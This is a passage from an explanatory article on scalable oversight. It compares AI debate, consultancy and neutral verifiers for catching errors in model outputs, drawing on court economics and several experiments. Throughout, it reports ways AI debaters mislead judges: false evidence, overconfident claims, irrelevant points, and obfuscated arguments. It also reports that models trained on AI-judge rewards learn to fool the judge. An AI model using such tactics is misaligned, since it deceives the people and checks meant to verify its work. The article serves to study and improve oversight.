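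Economists later tested a version of this scale on 234 students in Lausanne, who played in pairs as doctor and patient. The doctor chose whether to pay for careful treatment, and if the patient came to harm, both sides could spend money on a lawsuit over damages of 100 units. The side that spent more won, but the side in the right had a head start of 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. In rounds without a chance to settle, students spent an average of 53 units each in the adversarial version and 41 in the inquisitorial one, compared with the model's predictions of 40 and 15. Doctors chose careful treatment 45% of the time in the adversarial version and 56% in the inquisitorial one, but with a chance to settle, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

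Careful doctors won more often under the inquisitorial version, and careless ones less often. This is weak evidence about finding errors, because nobody in the experiment had to find anything out. The result follows from the head start given to the side that deserves to win, which represents a judge whose own findings already favor that side. On the model's assumptions, the right side wins 52% of trials with a head start of 20 and about 75% with a head start of 70.

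Economists disagree about whether the adversarial procedure costs more. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains, finds that in a model of criminal courts, it always reaches a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. The inquisitorial procedure may still be the better choice, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas a party's wealth limits that spending in an adversarial system.

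In *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025) also find that inequality between the parties matters. In their model, the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched. Once one party has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, the inquisitorial system does better, since the judge can limit how far that party biases the information. Shin's adversarial court, by contrast, gains from having one well-informed party, but that is a different kind of advantage. Shin's parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, so a better-informed party mostly gives the court more to go on, whereas Habib and his co-authors consider an advantage in slanting what the court hears.

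### Predictions for checking AI outputs

What follows is inference from studies of people and from models of courts, none of which tested AI systems.

When only one agent can see the decisive fact, the verifier design should catch more errors. Suppose the agent that summarized the supply contract found a later amendment changing the notice period but left it out of the summary. A debater who has only the original contract is like Mr. Right without a clue. It may attack the summary vigorously and never mention an amendment. A verifier that can open the agent's search log, or ask which documents it consulted, has something like the inquisitorial referee's powers. The prediction does not apply to a verifier that receives only the finished summary, because it has none of those powers.

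When both sides have clues, debate should do better. If both debaters have the contract, the one attacking the summary might notice that "30 days" appears only in the clause on disputed invoices and ask the other where the notice period comes from. This prediction is weaker than the first. In the experiments, a party received the clue, but a developer can give a verifier every document that a debater gets. Debate would then keep an advantage only if being assigned to find an error makes a model search harder. The results from the law students offer some support for that, but only students with a weak case searched harder, and they had money at stake.

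The type of error probably matters too. If one of a summary's 40 statements is a disastrous mistake, a debater who presents the worst statement serves the user better than a verifier that averages 40 scores. A verifier can avoid this problem by rejecting any summary with even one serious failure. For judging overall quality, the average is usually safer, because a debater can make one unusual passage look typical.

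Shin's result suggests a test that would be easy to run. Researchers could tell the judge how often the fault-finding debater has found real errors in the past, and see whether the judge trusts an output more when that debater finds none. A debater assigned to attack will always say something, so the judge would have to treat an attack without a checkable quotation as if the debater had said nothing. The human deciders in Block and Parker's data did not reason this way, and a judge model might need explicit instructions to do so.

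The results on spending apply less well to AI systems, because litigants choose how much to spend, whereas a developer can cap the tokens that debaters use. Emons and Fluet's point about stakes may still apply. If a missed error would do serious damage, it makes sense to check every output instead of waiting for an agent to raise an objection, and a developer can do that with either design.

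## How debaters' incentives expose or hide errors

Litigants look for each other's mistakes because they want to win. Irving and colleagues hoped AI debaters would do the same, and their 2018 proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They present this claim as empirical, and it may hold for some kinds of question but not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) conjectures that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible while looking for details that the opponent missed. The paper also expresses the hope that self-play (training a model against copies of itself) would find this strategy, and that the trained debaters would be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

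### Why a short debate can settle a long question

Refuting can be easier than lying, as in a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below about a million, and also gives the count for each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until a single number is left, after about 20 splits. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime. Alice always loses with a false total if Bob is competent, so her best strategy is to start with the true one.

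Irving and colleagues make the general point using complexity theory. A judge with modest computing power who checks a single answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which also includes problems such as perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The researchers call this only an analogy because they do not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

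Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters competed to convince it by choosing those pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could pick a misleading pixel but could not alter it. They consider this essential, because debate cannot work if the evidence a debater reveals may be false. The supply contract example meets this condition as long as a person or a program checks each quotation against the text.

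### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he can count the primes in each half himself, so he always knows which half to challenge. Researchers later worried about "obfuscated arguments", in which the opponent cannot tell which part to challenge.

Suppose Alice values a company through a chain of 200 estimates, each of which looks reasonable. Bob knows from a comparable sale that her total is far too high, but he can't tell what in the chain is wrong. If only one estimate is wrong and he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 200 chance of picking it. If he misses, the judge finds nothing wrong with the estimate he picked and rules for Alice. Alice may not know where the mistake is either, so she isn't necessarily lying.

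The judge has no good rule for such cases, because accepting every long argument that survives a challenge produces misses, and distrusting long arguments produces false alarms. Training could make these arguments more common, since a debater rewarded for winning may drift towards them without anyone intending it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different form of debate to address the problem. A verifier could also struggle with such arguments, since it could inspect all 200 estimates and find each one reasonable.

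### Three kinds of debate on the same errors

The 2018 claim concerns trained debaters, but most of the available evidence comes from models prompted to debate without that training. Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of prompted debaters on error detection, first published in October 2025 as *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*. Unless stated otherwise, the results here come from their later revision.

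The study uses ReaLMistake, a benchmark of model responses in which people have marked objective errors. It has three tasks: writing a math word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. Each task has 140 responses from GPT-4, of which 62% to 63% contain an error, and 160 from Llama 2, of which about 80% do. The checking model only classifies each response as containing an error or not, so the study measures error detection but not correction.

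The baseline for the debates is a single model that reads the task and the response and gives a verdict. This is in effect the simplest possible verifier, with no tools and no agent to send the work back to. The study is therefore one of the closer comparisons between the two designs, although it does not test a verifier that can investigate.

The case for using two models is that they tend to make different mistakes. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and a perfect judge would always pick that one. Chen and colleagues estimate that such a judge would remove more than 30% of the errors when GPT-4 is paired with Llama 2, but few or none when Llama 2 is paired with Llama 3.1. The reductions were larger for models from different companies. Even a large reduction is easy to overrate, because disagreement only helps if the judge can tell which model is right. A coin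 toss would be right on half of the first model's errors, so by the same calculation it would remove 50% of them.

The table shows the average F2 score over the three tasks for GPT-4's responses, on a scale of 0 to 100. In procedures with a judge, the first model in each pair also serves as the judge. "Voting" combines the models' verdicts without discussion.

| Pair of models | Stronger model alone | Voting | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
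|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

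For every pair of models, competitive debate scored 2 to 57 points below the stronger model alone. Consensus-seeking debate beat both models when they were about equally good. When one model was weaker, this format scored between the pair's average and the stronger model's score. Collaborative debate scored highest of the debate formats in all six comparisons, but it beat a single model by at most about 4 points. With GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small, it scored 3 points below the single model.

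Those results come from single runs. Chen and colleagues repeated the first four pairs ten times with some randomness in the models' replies. In those repeats, collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6. For the two evenly matched pairs, collaborative debate beat the stronger model working alone by 2.6 and 2.1 points. Adding Mistral Small as a partner raised Llama's result by about 2.5 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by about 1.5.

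The first two rows of the table contain the same two models, yet competitive debate scored 24 points higher when Llama was the first debater and the judge. In a separate test, changing the judge moved the competitive score by 22.9 points and the collaborative score by only 0.03. Much of competitive debate's poor result may therefore be because GPT-4o-mini judges competitive debates badly.

In competitive debate, the two models also argue every case, even when they agree at the start. When the researchers let them skip those cases, as in collaborative debate, competitive debate's score rose but stayed below collaborative debate's for every pair of models.

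### The misses and false alarms behind the scores

As noted earlier, a check can get a high F2 score on this benchmark simply by flagging everything. Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights precision and recall equally. The two scores together are enough to work out the actual misses and false alarms. These are the counts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 on the answerability task, with GPT-4o-mini as first debater and judge:

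| Check | Errors caught, of 87 | Misses | False alarms, of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 19 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 62 | 25 | 33 |
| Competitive debate | 32 | 55 | 12 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 74 | 13 | 39 |
| Collaborative debate | 78 | 9 | 42 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 0 | 53 |

Competitive debate missed almost three times as many errors as GPT-4o-mini did alone, but raised fewer than a third as many false alarms. It flagged 37% of the wrong responses and 23% of the correct ones, a gap of 14 points. Collaborative debate flagged 90% and 79%, a gap of 10 points, and the gap for GPT-4o-mini alone was only 5. None of these checks was good at telling wrong responses from correct ones. On this task, competitive debate mainly made the judge less likely to report an error.

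Competitive debate with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 flagged 10 of the 87 wrong responses (11%) and 10 of the 53 correct ones (19%), so it was more likely to flag a correct response than a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 alone flagged 47 of the wrong responses (54%) and 17 of the correct ones (32%). This 22-point gap was much larger than GPT-4o-mini's, but R1's F2 score was 18 points lower because it flagged fewer responses overall.

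The better check depends on what happens to the flagged outputs. Someone who must avoid missing errors would choose collaborative debate, but would then have to review 120 of the 140 responses.

### Equal budgets and different models

A debate uses more computation than a single verdict, so Chen and colleagues also tested the simpler methods with more computation. At about 14,700 tokens per case, collaborative debate still scored higher on F2 than majority voting over 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1. Voting with samples from both models levelled off at an F2 of about 82 by 28 calls. Collaborative debate used roughly 15% more tokens than competitive debate, too few to explain the gap between their scores. In these comparisons, the researchers did not give the extra computation to a verifier with tools or sources.

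The benefit depended on having two different models. When both debaters were GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate averaged 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone, and competitive debate averaged 61.2. With the much weaker Mistral 7B as judge, the two averages fell to 74.4 and 53.2. This supports the earlier concern that two copies of one model miss the same errors.

Most of the models used are old. The GPT-4 version that wrote the responses dates from June 2023, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 from mid-2024, and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Current models are far stronger, and their mistakes are probably harder to spot. A better judge might make competitive debate work, or better debaters might mislead the judge more effectively. We can't tell from these results which would happen.

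### How the debaters misled the judge

Chen and colleagues call the problem debate hacking and describe three forms of it. Some debaters gave false evidence by misreading the task's requirements, such as one who claimed that including the cost of a scooter was unnecessary. Others made overconfident claims, such as calling the opposing view "fundamentally flawed". The rest argued about issues irrelevant to the verdict.

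In the contract example, a debater defending the 30-day deadline might say that notice periods are a matter of interpretation, or praise the summary's clear structure. A judge who has the contract could ignore both points, but GPT-4o-mini often seems to have taken such points into account. More rounds made the results of competitive debate worse but made little difference to collaborative debate.

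The researchers also had an independent rater examine individual claims in debates where the models initially disagreed. Collaborative debaters made the largest share of claims that the evidence supported, and competitive debaters made the largest share that it contradicted.

Another test checked whether the methods found the same mistakes as the human annotators, so that a method got no credit for flagging a response for the wrong reason. The researchers sorted the mistakes in the math task into five categories and used Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters. Collaborative debate found a larger share of the mistakes than DeepSeek-R1 alone in two categories and the same share in three. It found 44% of violations of a required number format, while DeepSeek-R1 alone and competitive debate each found 38%. Competitive debate found no calculation errors, while DeepSeek-R1 alone found half. Some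 of these categories probably contain only a few cases.

### Why a judge may learn nothing from competing debaters

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a model of how an ideal judge weighs evidence. The judge starts with some odds that the response contains an error. Each message multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the message would be if there were an error than if there were none. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each message adds a positive or negative weight.

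Suppose the judge starts with even odds that the contract summary is wrong. A debater then produces a checked quotation of clause 9, which would be, say, 20 times more likely to turn up if the summary were wrong than if it were right. The odds that the summary is wrong become 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the debater had only said that the summary was badly flawed, the odds would have stayed even, because a debater assigned to attack would say that about any summary.

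If both debaters can make an equally convincing case whether or not they are right, their arguments give the judge no evidence of who is right, and the judge does best to decide from the two models' initial verdicts. Neither debater can then gain by arguing differently, so the situation is stable. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge in this position makes exactly as many errors as one who never heard the debate.

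The proof assumes that a lie can be made as convincing as the truth, which is the opposite of the 2018 claim, so it doesn't refute that claim. In the economic theory behind the proof, people can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it. In the experiments, however, a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. A debater could not produce a verified quotation of a clause that didn't exist, just as Shin's litigants could withhold proof but not forge it. Where such evidence exists, an ideal judge need not end up in a babbling equilibrium. The proof also doesn't predict the measured losses, because an ideal judge would be no worse off for hearing the debate, whereas real judge models did much worse after it.

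Chen and colleagues then rank the three procedures, with collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking second and competitive debate last. Such games can have several equilibria, some good for the judge and some bad. The ranking is not a like-for-like comparison, because the paper's definitions score competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best.

The choice of equilibrium matters most for consensus-seeking debate. In the theory, its agents are rewarded for agreeing, and they can agree that the contract summary is fine as easily as that it is wrong. At the worst equilibrium, they could all confidently miss an error. Competitive debate, at its best equilibrium, might include the outcome Irving and his co-authors hoped for, in which both debaters do well by telling the truth. The theory shows how competition can make debaters useless to a judge, but the ranking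 has to rest on the experiments.

### Is "seek the truth" an incentive?

In the theory, each collaborative debater is rewarded for how much information its message adds about the truth. The experiments did not include that reward, so the study compares sets of instructions rather than incentives. The researchers told the models that their mandate was "collaborative truth-seeking" but still assigned each of them an answer to defend.

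The large gaps in the table show that instructions can make a difference. The detailed instructions seem to matter less than the general request to cooperate, since removing the rules about quoting evidence, stating confidence and naming a weakness in one's own argument lowered the average F2 score only from 86.2 to about 85.6.

Telling a model about a reward does not guarantee the behavior the reward is meant to produce. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told models in a consensus-seeking debate that they would earn 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and that their goal was to maximize the total. The researchers hoped this would stop the models from giving up correct answers to agree with others. It did not significantly reduce such changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

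Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters on the reward in their theory. This would require knowing the truth, because the reward measures how much a message reveals about it. A competitive debater's reward requires only the judge's verdict. Collaborative debate may have the better incentive in theory, but, like a neutral verifier, it would be hard to train on questions without known answers.

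### When discussion corrects more than it spoils

In consensus-seeking debate, agents can correct their mistakes after reading the others' reasons, or they can abandon correct answers. A short calculation shows which effect wins. Let p be the share of answers that are right at the start, *a* the rate at which wrong answers become right, and *b* the rate at which right answers become wrong. After one round, the share of right answers is

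p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

This is higher than p only if (1 − p) × a is greater than p × b, or in other words if

a / b > p / (1 − p)

Discussion raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If 80 of 100 answers are right and discussion spoils 5% of them, it loses four, so it must correct more than four of the 20 wrong ones. At that starting accuracy, the rate of correcting wrong answers must be more than four times the rate of spoiling right ones. At 95% it must be more than 19 times as high, while at 50% it only has to be higher.

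*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) extends the calculation to several rounds. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves steadily towards a / (a + b), wherever it started. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, that point is 67%, so discussion improves agents that start below 67% and harms those that start above it. Agents that start at 50% improve to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76% and then to about 73%.

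If a verifier added to a debate blocked nine in ten harmful changes and let through nine in ten useful ones, it would make the ratio of *a* to *b* nine times as large.

### Changes of mind in practice

Wynn and colleagues measured how discussion affects groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested ten combinations of these models on 100 common-sense questions, 100 general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark and 100 grade-school math problems, with five repetitions. The agents discussed each question for two rounds and then took a majority vote, which the researchers compared with a vote on the agents' initial answers. The agents weren't checking anyone's output for errors, so the comparison measures final-answer accuracy.

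Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons and raised it in nine, although many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It lowered accuracy for all ten groups on the common-sense questions but raised it for six of the ten on math. The accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, while that of a group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on math.

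The formula implies that the second group corrected wrong answers at more than 7.6 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. In the first group the ratio was below 0.67, so a right answer was at least one and a half times as likely to be spoiled as a wrong one was to be corrected. The groups may differ because an arithmetic mistake is easy to demonstrate, while a common-sense answer usually isn't. That would fit the 2018 claim, since discussion helped most often where mistakes were easiest to refute.

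Wynn and colleagues also found that when agents changed between a right and a wrong answer, they more often went from right to wrong. This is less worrying for accurate agents, because they have more right answers to lose. Agents that are right 80% of the time and change their answers at random would make four times as many harmful changes as useful ones. The pattern is a bad sign for weak agents that are mostly wrong to begin with.

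Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and agents that held out in the first round gave in more easily in the second. So the two rates are not really constant. This matters especially for checking outputs, because the errors that most need catching may be the ones that only one agent notices. If only one of three agents spots the 60 days in clause 9, it is in the position where agents most often gave up a correct answer. Agents may have given in more readily because they were prompted to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice".

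*PACE* tested this pressure on five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each held part of the evidence, and the evidence they shared pointed to a wrong answer. An agent whose four peers all gave that wrong answer abandoned it only 4.4% of the time after reading their messages. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages with ones about a different question, the figure was 63%. In 94% of cases, at least one agent also failed to mention a clue that it alone had been given.

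Discussion can also hide errors without changing accuracy much. On 250 harder general knowledge questions, five copies of the same small model ended a debate unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Disagreement between agents is a useful warning that an output needs checking, and consensus-seeking debate tends to remove it. A developer can keep the warning at no extra cost by recording each agent's verdict before the discussion and sending any output they disagreed on to a person or a verifier, even if they later agree.

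## What a judge gains from hearing a debate

The agents in those discussions were near equals, and no judge decided between them. Irving and colleagues considered a judge who knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Experiments have tested both kinds of judge, mostly comparing debate with a consultant rather than a neutral verifier.

### Judges who could not read the story

In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which amounted to at most about 2% of an average story per round. In 91% of debates, the judge started out giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

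As reported earlier, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or quotation, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. After consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters would make debate better and consultancy worse.

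When GPT-4 did the arguing, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not prompted it well enough. The human results also have a weakness, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates.

The study did not test a neutral verifier. Every annotator who had read these stories without a time limit had answered the questions correctly, so an honest verifier with access to the story would probably have scored well above 84%. The ten-point gain from debate matters when no one who can read the source can be trusted.

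Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between stronger models also help weaker models that judge without seeing the text. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over an unaided judge with the same information as the debaters.

### Weaker models judging code, puzzles and math

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave the judge all the information the debaters had. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem from CodeContests+ or a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A second model read the solution and said whether it agreed and why. After the two exchanged rebuttals, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Code counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution if it exactly matched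 the right grid.

The researchers call the second model a critic, although it may endorse a solution as well as attack it. No model is assigned a side, so this isn't competitive debate. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' summary of their work, objected that the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and called it collaborative.

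The judges were scored by macro-F1. On one set of programming problems, where 73.7% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted every solution would score only 42 out of 100.

The table gives macro-F1 scores from the summary, which added math problems in June 2026. The first model in each pair is the debater and the second is the judge.

| Task | Models | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
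|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Math | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
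| Math | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The paper itself covers the five pairs on code and puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by 15.7 points for the Opus pair and by 14.0 for both the Gemini pair and the larger Qwen pair. The other two pairs showed no detectable gain, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The answer-only judge is the closest to a neutral verifier here. It sees the problem and the solution, without arguments or tools, so it cannot run the code. For the three pairs that gained, debate also beat this judge by 15 to 19 points.

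The results were different in math. With the gpt-oss pair, debate scored 6.4 points above consultancy but slightly below the answer-only judge. With the smaller Qwen pair, it scored 3.4 points above consultancy but 5 points below the answer-only judge. According to the summary, consultants persuaded weaker judges to accept wrong solutions, so much of debate's apparent advantage in math may come from consultants misleading judges.

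### Fewer misses, for most of the pairs that gained

For the larger Qwen pair on code, the reported scores and the judge's acceptance rates are enough to calculate the misses and false alarms.

| What the judge read | Wrong solutions accepted (misses) | Correct solutions rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | about 65% | about 6% |
| Consultancy | 62% | 5% |
| Answer and one critique | about 30% | about 5% |
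| Full debate | 33% | 5% |

Compared with consultancy, debate roughly halved the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted, from about 158 to about 85 of 257, and left the number of correct solutions it rejected almost unchanged. The Gemini judge improved in a similar way. When it read a critique as well as the answer, it accepted wrong solutions 20.5 percentage points less often and correct ones 12.3 points more often than when it saw the answer alone.

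The Opus pair gained for a different reason. Its judge had tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. With a critique, it accepted correct solutions 33.3 points more often, but accepted wrong ones 8.5 points more often. Its score rose because it rejected fewer correct solutions, though it probably missed more errors.

The 14-point gain on code also depended on a weak baseline. The skeptical wording in the judge's prompt had lowered the consultancy score. Debate's lead over consultancy fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and to 3.3 points with the original prompt and a 122-billion-parameter judge. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate's score stayed between 83 and 85 throughout.

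That larger judge scored 80.1 from the answer alone, while the smaller one scored 83.3 after a full debate between two copies of the larger model. A developer who can run the larger model in a debate could instead have it check each solution once, at a loss of about 3 points.

Extra computation alone does not explain debate's advantage on code. When the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen pair did not improve significantly and the smaller pair got worse. They did not run this control on the puzzles.

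### A better critic, and a judge that follows it

The paper concludes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three pairs that gained, the critic's own verdicts were more accurate than those of the answer-only judge. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage.

Judges in the successful pairs ended up within 3 points of the critic's score. The critic was doing a verifier's job, since it read the problem and the solution and reached a verdict without having a side to defend. Using that verdict directly would have worked about as well as holding the debate.

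A judge could still be worth having if it caught the critic's mistakes, but there isn't much sign that it does. In the summary, the judge's recall for the larger Qwen pair is 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which may explain some of the gap, but the researchers write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

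Their review of transcripts is more encouraging. In the successful pairs, the judge did some checking of its own in 78% to 100% of its correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise mostly summarized what the debaters had said. The two findings are compatible, since a judge can work through a solution and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Every judge also came from the same developer as its critic, so correlated errors could make the critic's mistakes harder for the judge to notice.

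The benefit of the debate came from a single independent critique, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and one critique gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

This result is about judging finished answers, and training may be different. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on rewards from an AI judge. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the work, models trained this way learn to fool the judge into rewarding bad answers, and adding an opponent reduces this. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the first debater could answer the opponent, less reliable when the opponent had the last word,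 and least reliable with no opponent. With a judge of normal strength, letting the first debater reply made no difference.

### An earlier attempt that failed

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges who saw only the answers did as well as or better than judges in either procedure. Both debaters wrote their own solutions. When both were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse.

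Some of the judge's apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a judge that heard a debate accepted 90% of the solutions labeled wrong, compared with 30% for a judge that saw only the answer. The researchers later reviewed all 1,140 tasks and found problems in 57% of them, such as tests that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge accepted their code, which the benchmark counted as a missed error.

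After this, the researchers dropped the two-solution format and several datasets. Those decisions were reasonable, and they list what they dropped. But they chose the later setup after seeing other setups fail, so its gains could shrink when another group repeats the work.

### People who start with a mistaken belief

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires and other institutions had people and models judge the same debates for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing claims in three turns each, and the judge chose a claim before and after reading the debate.

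The paper's five experiments had 507 participants in total. The main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain.

The participants started below the 50% that guessing between two options would give, because of how the researchers built the test. They first asked a general question, such as whether anyone has developed reliable supersonic aircraft, and kept about equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly. They also wrote each false claim to fit the wrong answer to that question. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably reject the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and choose the false claim that it only funded research into them.

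Only 20% of the 45 people with a wrong general belief therefore chose the true claim before the debate. Of the 47 with the right belief, only 61.7% did, perhaps because someone can know that such aircraft exist and still know little about American policy on them. In total, 38 of the 92 were right. After the debate, 44.4% of the first group and 70.2% of the second chose the true claim.

Bad luck may also have played a part, since starting accuracy averaged 48.5% across all the human experiments. If some participants guessed badly by chance at first, their accuracy would have risen somewhat even without a debate.

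In the single-adviser control, 80 other people questioned one copy of Opus 4.5 that argued for an assigned claim. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups' final scores are only nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. The changes of mind are more informative, with 19 people switching from the wrong claim to the true one after the debates and 4 switching the other way. After questioning the single adviser, 16 people switched to the true claim and 18 switched to the wrong one. The adviser still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debates did.

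Combining several people's judgments helped further. The researchers formed groups of three from participants who had read the same debate and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with one another after reading it did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

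An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and also grouped judges by their prior beliefs. According to the Buenos Aires paper, debate also beat consultancy, which uses a one-sided adviser, in that study, but people gained less because they started out more accurate. Model judges given human-like personas did better than both people and models without personas.

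### Models judging the same claims

The Buenos Aires researchers did not give people a neutral verifier either, and told them not to look anything up. But they had models choose between the claims before reading any debate, which amounts to a simple verifier working from memory.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
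| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the model judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after hearing a single consultant, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate did not clearly beat consultancy for that judge.

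Even Gemma, a small model, was right more often before the debate than people were after it. For claims like these, a person would do better to ask a neutral model than to read a debate between two models. The experiment is meant to represent questions on which no model's unsupported answer can be trusted, but its claims were probably in the models' training data.

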